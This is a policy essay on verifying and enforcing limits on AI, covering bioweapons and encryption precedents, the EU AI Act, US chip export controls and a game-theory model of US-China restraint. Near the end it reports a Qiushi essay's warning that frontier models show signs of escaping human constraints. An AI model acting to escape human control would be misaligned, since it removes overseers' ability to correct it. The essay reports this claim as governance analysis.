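The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and the wider programme, which included military laboratories, was larger. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and its engineers built plants that could produce anthrax by the tonne.

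In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some leading American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could visit the plant to check. Satellites were little help, because a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory.

Defectors finally exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale, which astonished Western intelligence agencies. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few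 years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack. Daley lists export controls as another point of dispute. The concern about cheats was serious. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon team built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, partly to find out whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. The factory produced a harmless relative of anthrax. Visits to declared sites would not have found a plant that small, but they might well have made it harder to run something as big as Biopreparat. The convention still has no inspectors.

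### Encryption

During the Cold War the United States treated encryption as a weapon. Its export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods or technology abroad, were meant to let intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. In the early 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell encryption to foreigners, and could usually get one only for software with short keys, typically 40 bits.

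A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers and took eight days to find a 40-bit key used by exported American software. American customers could buy 128-bit versions of the same software. Trying every 128-bit key on the same computers would have taken 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long.

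The controls could not stop software from crossing borders. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book because the controls did not cover printed matter, and anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan it.

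By the late 1990s, American export controls on encryption had few defenders outside law enforcement and intelligence. Foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products, many of them strong, so the controls cost American firms sales while doing little to keep strong encryption from foreign buyers. Banks and shops needed secure connections to do business online. A federal court also ruled that source code was speech, which raised doubts about whether the controls were constitutional. The government moved most commercial encryption to a looser licensing system in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail products after a single review.

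The export controls on encryption partly succeeded from the government's point of view, since they probably slowed the spread of strong encryption for several years. But they also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### Gene research

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in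 June 1976, 16 months after the meeting.

The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions that took NIH money. Researchers who broke them could lose their funding. Committees at each institution checked experiments. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily. Some researchers violated them. In 1977 a journalist at *Science* revealed that a laboratory in San Francisco had used an unapproved piece of bacterial DNA in the race to clone the insulin gene. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and the NIH cut his funding. From 1978 the NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as experiments came to look less dangerous than people had feared.

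Sixteen months was fast for the 1970s, but at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an AI model's time horizon would grow about 22-fold in that period. The NIH had advantages that most AI regulators lack. It already paid for much of the research, so it needed no new statute, and the leading scientists had asked for restrictions before an industry formed around the technique. Genentech, the first big company to use it, was founded in April 1976.

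The organisers at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret programme to apply the methods under discussion to weapons. The guidelines worked on people who mostly wanted to be careful, but they had no effect on the Soviet programme.

### Telling military from civilian use

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why inspectors could monitor some technologies and not others. They compare 24 military technologies on two variables, which they call distinguishability and integration.

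Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly a country could convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, outsiders need closer access to detect a violation. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector is likely to learn about unrelated weapons or commercial secrets. Arms control is therefore hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both sectors use it widely, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". This extends earlier work by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, who argued that arms control is rare because monitoring that could reveal cheating often reveals too much else.

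Long-range rockets became easier to control once the United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other's missiles from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch pads, so the Americans demanded inspections at both missile and space launch sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The two countries could then agree to limits and check them from outside each other's territory, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other "national technical means".

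By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and companies relied on satellites for many purposes.

Vaynman and Volpe rate the main cases as follows:

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
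| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | Low | Low | Limits with various kinds of checks |
| Nuclear | No | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | No | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological since 1953 | No | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | High | High | No treaty |
| AI (a forecast) | No | High | High | They expect attempts at control to fail |

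They leave encryption out because it is not a weapon in itself, but say that most of the technologies they excluded for such reasons would be both indistinguishable and highly integrated. This description fits encryption well, since the same program can protect a bank transfer or an army's orders. Gene splicing was equally hard to sort into military and civilian uses in 1975, but hardly any industry used it yet. The NIH therefore acted while integration was still low, before gene splicing became part of medicine and farming.

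The theory explains the nuclear and space cases better than the difference between chemical and biological weapons. The table rates those two identically, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons outside the dead zone because only specialised military units used them, but the same was true of biological weapons. Quantity probably matters too, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, while a laboratory can grow a biological one from a small sample when needed. Timing probably also matters, because diplomats finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their stocks. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics affects the outcome and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

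### AI between uranium and software

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because only its code would reveal a military purpose, and governments will not show rivals code that they also use in many other weapons and products. Daley places the computing clusters that train frontier models somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Baker is more hopeful that rules can be verified for training that needs thousands of specialised chips, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Vaynman and Volpe consider AI systems in general, while Daley and Baker focus on the hardware behind large training runs.

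That hardware resembles uranium in useful ways. Getting weapons-grade material is the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb, which is why the IAEA concentrates on it, and a frontier developer similarly needs a great many advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest data centres draw gigawatts of power and are easy to recognise.

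But inspectors can learn less from a data centre than from an enrichment plant. Uranium gives off radiation, and a swab can pick up stray particles long after work has stopped, as inspectors showed at three Iranian sites. Chips leave no such trace of past computations. Uranium-235 also has few uses, whereas a single computing cluster may run a commercial chatbot, analyse intelligence and train a military model. Anyone checking one of these activities could therefore learn about the others.

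The number of chips needed to train a given AI model also falls over time, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. Critics think the true figure is several times lower, but it doesn't change from year to year, so the IAEA's members could take six years, from 1991 to 1997, to write the Additional Protocol. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for AI, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,800 two years later. Even if the gain is smaller for small runs, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller violations.

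Once training ends, AI is much more like software. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer publishes them, a government can no more recall them than it could recall PGP. Theft is also more rewarding than it was for nuclear weapons. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to make the plutonium and build a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model almost at once, on far fewer chips than it took to train.

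Like biology, AI is getting cheaper, and its harmless and dangerous work are closely mixed. Researchers can use the same model to design a vaccine or a pathogen, just as they can use the same fermenter to produce either. A ban on large training runs would not cover harmful uses of existing models, which is a reason to consider a different kind of rule. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to restrict how states use a technology, as the Geneva Protocol did for chemical and biological weapons, than to limit who has it. Other countries can observe an attack more easily than they can inspect a computer program. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a government can respond only after the damage is done, so such a rule is a poor defence against an irreversible catastrophe.

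Limits on large training runs could give an earlier warning, but governments would have to develop the checks much faster than they did for nuclear weapons. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing that scientists and companies could begin, perhaps unofficially, before governments agree on a treaty.

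## Reaching foreign developers without their government's consent

Joint testing requires a willing partner. A government without one can still pressure a developer abroad by restricting the developer's access to customers or chips. The European Union mainly restricts access to customers, through the AI Act, while the United States mainly restricts access to chips, through export controls.

### Selling into the European Union

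The EU's AI Act is extraterritorial, meaning it applies to people and companies abroad. It covers any developer that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A European bank therefore can't avoid the Act by having a contractor outside the EU score its loan applications with AI.

A foreign developer of a general-purpose model usually has to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the model's documentation for the AI Office and must resign if it finds that the developer is breaking the AI Act. The AI Office can demand information, test the model, fine the developer and require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

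These duties can affect people far outside Europe. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test for the AI Office also covers the version sold in Japan or Brazil. Duties that concern only the finished product have less effect abroad, because a company can add a label or switch off a feature only for European users.

A company may also leave if complying would cost more than its European business is worth. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Meta withheld some models from the EU for longer. In 2024 it complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its licence for Llama 3.2 gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the models that process images.

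When a developer leaves the European market, Europeans lose access to its product but still face some of the danger. A criminal in another country can use the model to attack a European hospital, and the developer's own experiments are no safer than before.

### Open weights and unpaid fines

The EU AI Act still applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market. If the developer clearly excludes Europe, a company that builds the model into a European product takes on the developer's duties. The AI Office can reach that company, though the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

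The Act also imposes fewer duties on developers of open models. A developer that publishes a model under a free licence is exempt from most of the paperwork and needs no representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the standard formula, pretraining took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The developer of a new open model trained with that much compute would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk for some other reason.

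In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the weights of its R1 model stayed on public sites, where Italians could still download them.

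Fines are hard to collect from a company with no local assets. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total for using Europeans' photographs. Clearview said that EU law did not apply to it, and the privacy group noyb reported in October 2025 that the company was ignoring the fines. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's regulatory penalties, and a Chinese court is unlikely to collect one for the EU's AI Office.

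Regulators can still act against those within their reach. Sweden fined its own police for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority considered making the company's directors personally liable. The AI Office could similarly act against the app stores, cloud companies and business customers of a foreign AI developer. Losing them would hurt a developer that wants European revenue, but it would not stop one that sells only at home from training its next model as it pleased.

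### Why the United States can control chips made abroad

Every frontier developer needs chips, including those with no European customers. Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries. Nvidia or AMD designs it, and TSMC usually makes the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. TSMC relies on ASML's machines and on American tools and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers foreign goods made with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that ignored the rule would risk losing its tools and spare parts.

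The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which has limited Chinese production. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, collected forecasts in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Estimates of the share of Huawei's AI chips that work ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's newest chips. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained stockpiled TSMC processors and Korean memory.

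### What China has been able to buy

The US rules on finished chips have changed direction several times:

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that are both very fast and very quick at exchanging data with other chips | Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts chips by processing power, whatever their connections | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 for China |
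| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Chinese regulators bar companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Agrees to license the H200 | Few chips arrive before August 2026 |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Too early to tell |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the reversal on the H20, which took three months. The H200 was a much larger concession. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) rates it as almost six times as powerful as the H20 and estimates that Chinese developers could use it to match American training clusters at about 50 per cent higher cost.

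Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell the H200 case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. It approved 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. Based on IFP's figures, 879,000 H200s would have more processing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

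Most of the approved chips never reached China, partly because Beijing did not want them to. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China admitted the chips case by case and that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

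IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers, because China had no comparable chip and had not restricted the H200. It had also predicted that any Chinese limits on Nvidia chips would be brief or narrow. So in 2026, Beijing's policy may have limited supply as much as Washington's did.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to infer the total from court cases, online listings and traders' accounts. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network dealing in at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is about 5,000 chips, or a few per cent of the middle estimate for 2024.

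Smuggling even a small share of American chips matters when the receiving country makes few of its own. IFP assumes that in 2026 American AI companies get three-quarters of American production, or about 5.17 million B300-equivalents, and that China makes 167,000, which gives the United States a 31-to-one advantage. If smugglers divert 4 per cent of American production to China, China gains another 276,000 and the advantage falls to about 11 to one. The 4 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why customs enforcement can matter as much as the wording of an export control.

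Chinese companies could also rent American chips legally, since the export rules covered shipping a chip but not using it over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

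The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. Tang reports that overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia or Iran, and that sellers face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Tang, the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule gives companies 90 days.

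Rented chips are easier to police than smuggled ones because the owner of the data centre knows who is paying and can cut off access. A front company can still hide the real customer. Chinese companies may also turn to data centres without American chips, although few of those are large enough for frontier training.

Enforcement also depends on the officials in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department, but a BIS press release (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that before. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed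 staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Chips that report their location

Several bills in Congress would have the government track exported chips. One, the Chip Security Act, would require export-controlled chips to include a way to confirm their location.

The usual proposal uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the time the reply takes. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in China, because a round trip to Hainan, the nearest large part of the country, would take about 13 milliseconds. Someone could delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't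 send the signal faster than light to make it look closer.

A smuggler could extract the key and answer from another device, or keep the chip offline. Officials could at least use a missing reply to identify which buyer to visit, which they can't easily do today. The method would not show who is using a chip remotely, and it would not help with older chips that nobody updates. Nvidia could also lose sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them. The same technique could help monitor a treaty, in which case the buyer's government would have agreed to it.

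### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

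The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so any figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

The type of test matters even more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag twice as long for GLM-5.3, which also comes from a Chinese company and is the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

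At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader would have a little over half its time horizon, and a model six or seven months behind would have between a quarter and a third. These comparisons leave out closed Chinese models and American companies' unreleased models.

### Whether the controls worked

Critics of the controls can point out that the gap is small and has not clearly widened in four years. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in its *Open-weight models* for October 2025 to four months for 2026 up to May, but both are short. The controls may have been meant to give American regulators time to deal with a dangerous capability before Chinese developers had it, but three months is less time than China took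 to adopt its rules on generative AI. The controls have also given Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

Supporters reply that without the controls Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. China had the engineers, the electricity and the money, and IFP notes that Chinese companies repeatedly named a shortage of chips as their biggest bottleneck. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The best public model is also a narrow measure of success, because a country short of chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers even if its best model scores well.

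Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of its rival's computing power would need roughly 13 months of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. The measured gap is only three to seven months, which the shortage of computing power alone doesn't explain. Chinese developers may have offset part of their shortage by copying published methods, training on the outputs of American models, concentrating their chips on fewer projects or renting computers abroad. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to develop models.

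Access to chips is not all that determines how far a developer lags behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, even though Amazon could buy all the chips it wanted. The length of a lag, whether a few months or less, is therefore weak evidence about whether chip controls had any effect.

Records of how many chips each Chinese developer used, and whether it bought, rented or smuggled them, would help most to settle the question. If Kimi K3.1 Pro took as much computation as its American counterparts, the controls failed to limit training and the lag has other causes. If it took far less, chips may still be the constraint, and more of them could have produced a better model. Analysts would also need to know how much Chinese developers gained from copying American models, because copying would shorten the lag whatever happened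 to the chip supply.

Recent policy changes offer a natural experiment. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If their models improve faster over the next year than those of similar companies that got none, a shortage of chips was holding them back. Researchers could also check whether companies that lose rented computing under the November rule improve more slowly than similar companies that keep it. They would have to use private tests, because developers can tune a model to a public one. They would also have to allow for the possibility that Beijing gave import permits to the companies it already thought most promising.

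The evidence so far suggests that export controls reduced the amount of computing in China but did not keep its developers far from the frontier. The controls also don't make those developers more careful, because a company short of chips has no more reason to test its models for biological risks. The United States could try to change that by attaching safety duties to export licences, such as requiring a foreign data centre to report very large training runs. Such conditions would work only while buyers preferred American chips. According to IFP, Huawei doesn't plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

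### Military and intelligence projects at home

A government may have as much trouble applying civilian rules to its own secret work as to foreign developers. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company does the work. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Union had limited room to regulate these systems.

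The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. If Mistral sold a model to the public and the French army used it too, the Act would still cover the commercial model. It would not cover a separate system the company built only for the army. The duties on general-purpose models would also not apply to a ministry that trained its own model in secret and never put it on the market.

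Other rules have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU have signed, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. California and New York cannot regulate a federal intelligence agency, and the White House Accord covers only companies.

Such agencies may soon have enough computing power for this to matter. Press reports in May 2026 described a secret $9 billion package to supply the CIA, the National Security Agency and others with AI chips and infrastructure. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* repeats the figure, but its AI-generated summary is not independent confirmation. If the figure is right, the money would pay for 200,000 H100-equivalents, assuming each costs about $45,000 including its share of the building and power supply.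 Half of them could train a model using almost 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks. The agencies might prefer to run models that companies have already trained, but a legislature that relies on civilian law would have no right to know whether they were doing that or training their own.

Armed forces have internal rules, such as a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Legislators could impose firmer duties on classified AI projects, including tests by outsiders with security clearance and reports to a committee that meets in private. The US Congress already has two intelligence committees that could receive those reports, though they depend heavily on the agencies to tell them which projects exist.

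## Getting a rival government to accept limits

Market access and chip controls put pressure on companies but don't limit what a foreign government does in its own data centres. A country that wants such limits has to persuade its rival to accept them. Sceptics expect China either to refuse a serious agreement or to sign one and cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the sceptics would be right.

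### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or race ahead. The illustrative numbers below show how much each government values the result. Their order follows the sceptics' view that a government does best by racing while its rival holds back.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4 each | US 0, China 5 |
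| US races | US 5, China 0 | 2 each |

Suppose that if China holds back, the United States gets 5 points by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the higher score in both cases, and China's position is the same. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without checks doesn't help, because each side can sign it and race in secret.

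Now let d be the chance that the other side catches a cheat in time to respond. A cheat who is caught gets 1, which is less than the 2 from an open race because the rival starts racing too and adds penalties such as sanctions. Cheating against a restrained rival then pays on average

5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d.

Complying is worth 4 to a government, so it is better than cheating when d, the chance of being caught, is more than one quarter. A government could have almost a three-in-four chance of getting away with cheating and still do better by complying.

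The threshold depends heavily on detecting cheating in time. If a government has already gained so much by cheating that being caught still leaves it with a payoff of 3, its expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 2d, and the chance of detection, d, must exceed one half to deter it. If being caught leaves it with 4 or more, no inspection system will deter it.

Each government also faces its own chance of being caught cheating, d, which depends on how well the other can detect violations. A secret American project would probably be harder to hide than a Chinese one, because employees of American companies talk and the press is free. An agreement might therefore deter Washington but not Beijing, which is roughly what Dodge and Hochberg fear.

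Even with good detection, a government has to believe that its rival will comply. Let q be the probability that it will. If restraining alone always yields 0, restraint yields 4q on average, and racing yields (5 − 4d)q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when q is more than 2/(1 + 4d). This threshold is two-thirds when d is one half, and it falls to one half when d is three quarters. Wagman's claim that restraint can be rational without trust holds in this model only if a government has some confidence that the other side is constrained.

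### If a small lead is decisive

Some people expect the first country with a sufficiently powerful AI system to gain a permanent advantage over every other country. If so, racing alone might be worth 10 instead of 5. Cheating would then have an expected value of 10 − 9d, where d is the chance of detection, and restraint would be better only if d exceeded two thirds. If racing alone were worth 20, d would have to exceed about 84 per cent. Inspectors would also have less time to detect cheating, since a head start of a few weeks might be enough to gain the advantage.

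A decisive lead also weakens the threat of retaliation. Rival states normally deal with each other for decades, so a government that gains by cheating this year may lose the benefits of cooperation for many years afterwards. That threat is a weak deterrent if cheating would give the government such a large lead that its rival could never retaliate.

Daley points out that a country expecting such a lead would have no incentive to take part in monitoring, although the country behind might welcome it. Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain for a case where neither side can be sure that a small lead will last. The United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but they could still carry it out. Each government would give up some secrecy in return for warning of the other's work. This is easier to accept than a cap,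 but it leaves both free to race.

Fear of losing control of the technology has the opposite effect. A government that thinks a hastily built system might escape human control will see less value in building it first. If this lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, and of racing together from 2 to 1, restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival even if d is zero. Each side would still race if it expected the other to, because 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a government thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain itself.

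Both governments would have to fear losing control of AI. If only Washington did, Beijing would still face the original payoffs and would cheat unless d exceeded one quarter. An American negotiator therefore needs to know what Chinese leaders believe about this risk, as well as whether they keep their promises.

### The secrets that inspections expose

Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why rival governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both. A government needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting government could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow enough access to satisfy the other. They find this conflict in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991, in the early Cold War and in the military use of space, which by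 their count make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

To add this effect to the game, let s be the harm a government suffers because inspectors learn its secrets. The inspectors come whether the government complies or cheats, so s doesn't affect that choice, but it does affect the decision to sign. An agreement that both sides keep is now worth 4 − s, compared with 2 from an open race, so a government should refuse if s is more than 2, even if it would have kept every promise. A refusal to admit inspectors, like the Soviet resistance in the 1963 test-ban talks, is therefore weak evidence that a government plans to cheat.

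Daley notes that an inspector checking the size of an AI training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected side has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

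Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying shares less data, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home then cite the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make it easier both to detect violations and to spy, so it doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. A check that revealed compliance and very little else would help.

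### China's laws and statements

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, and they apply to companies, not to the Communist Party or the army. Since September 2025, they have also required companies to label AI-generated content.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). But China's cabinet had listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024, and no such law followed in either year.

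The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese leaders fear than a speech to foreigners would be. But the Party knows that foreigners read Qiushi too, and an essay doesn't commit the government to anything.

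At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States compete in AI but have more to gain from cooperating, and that people must keep control of the technology (Xinhua, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026). The foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of global rules (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries in November, a ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China has an interest in taking this position because the UN gives it far more influence than a group of American allies would.

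China is also racing to develop AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes tens of billions of dollars of Chinese state investment in AI and chips. It reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models as training data for their own.

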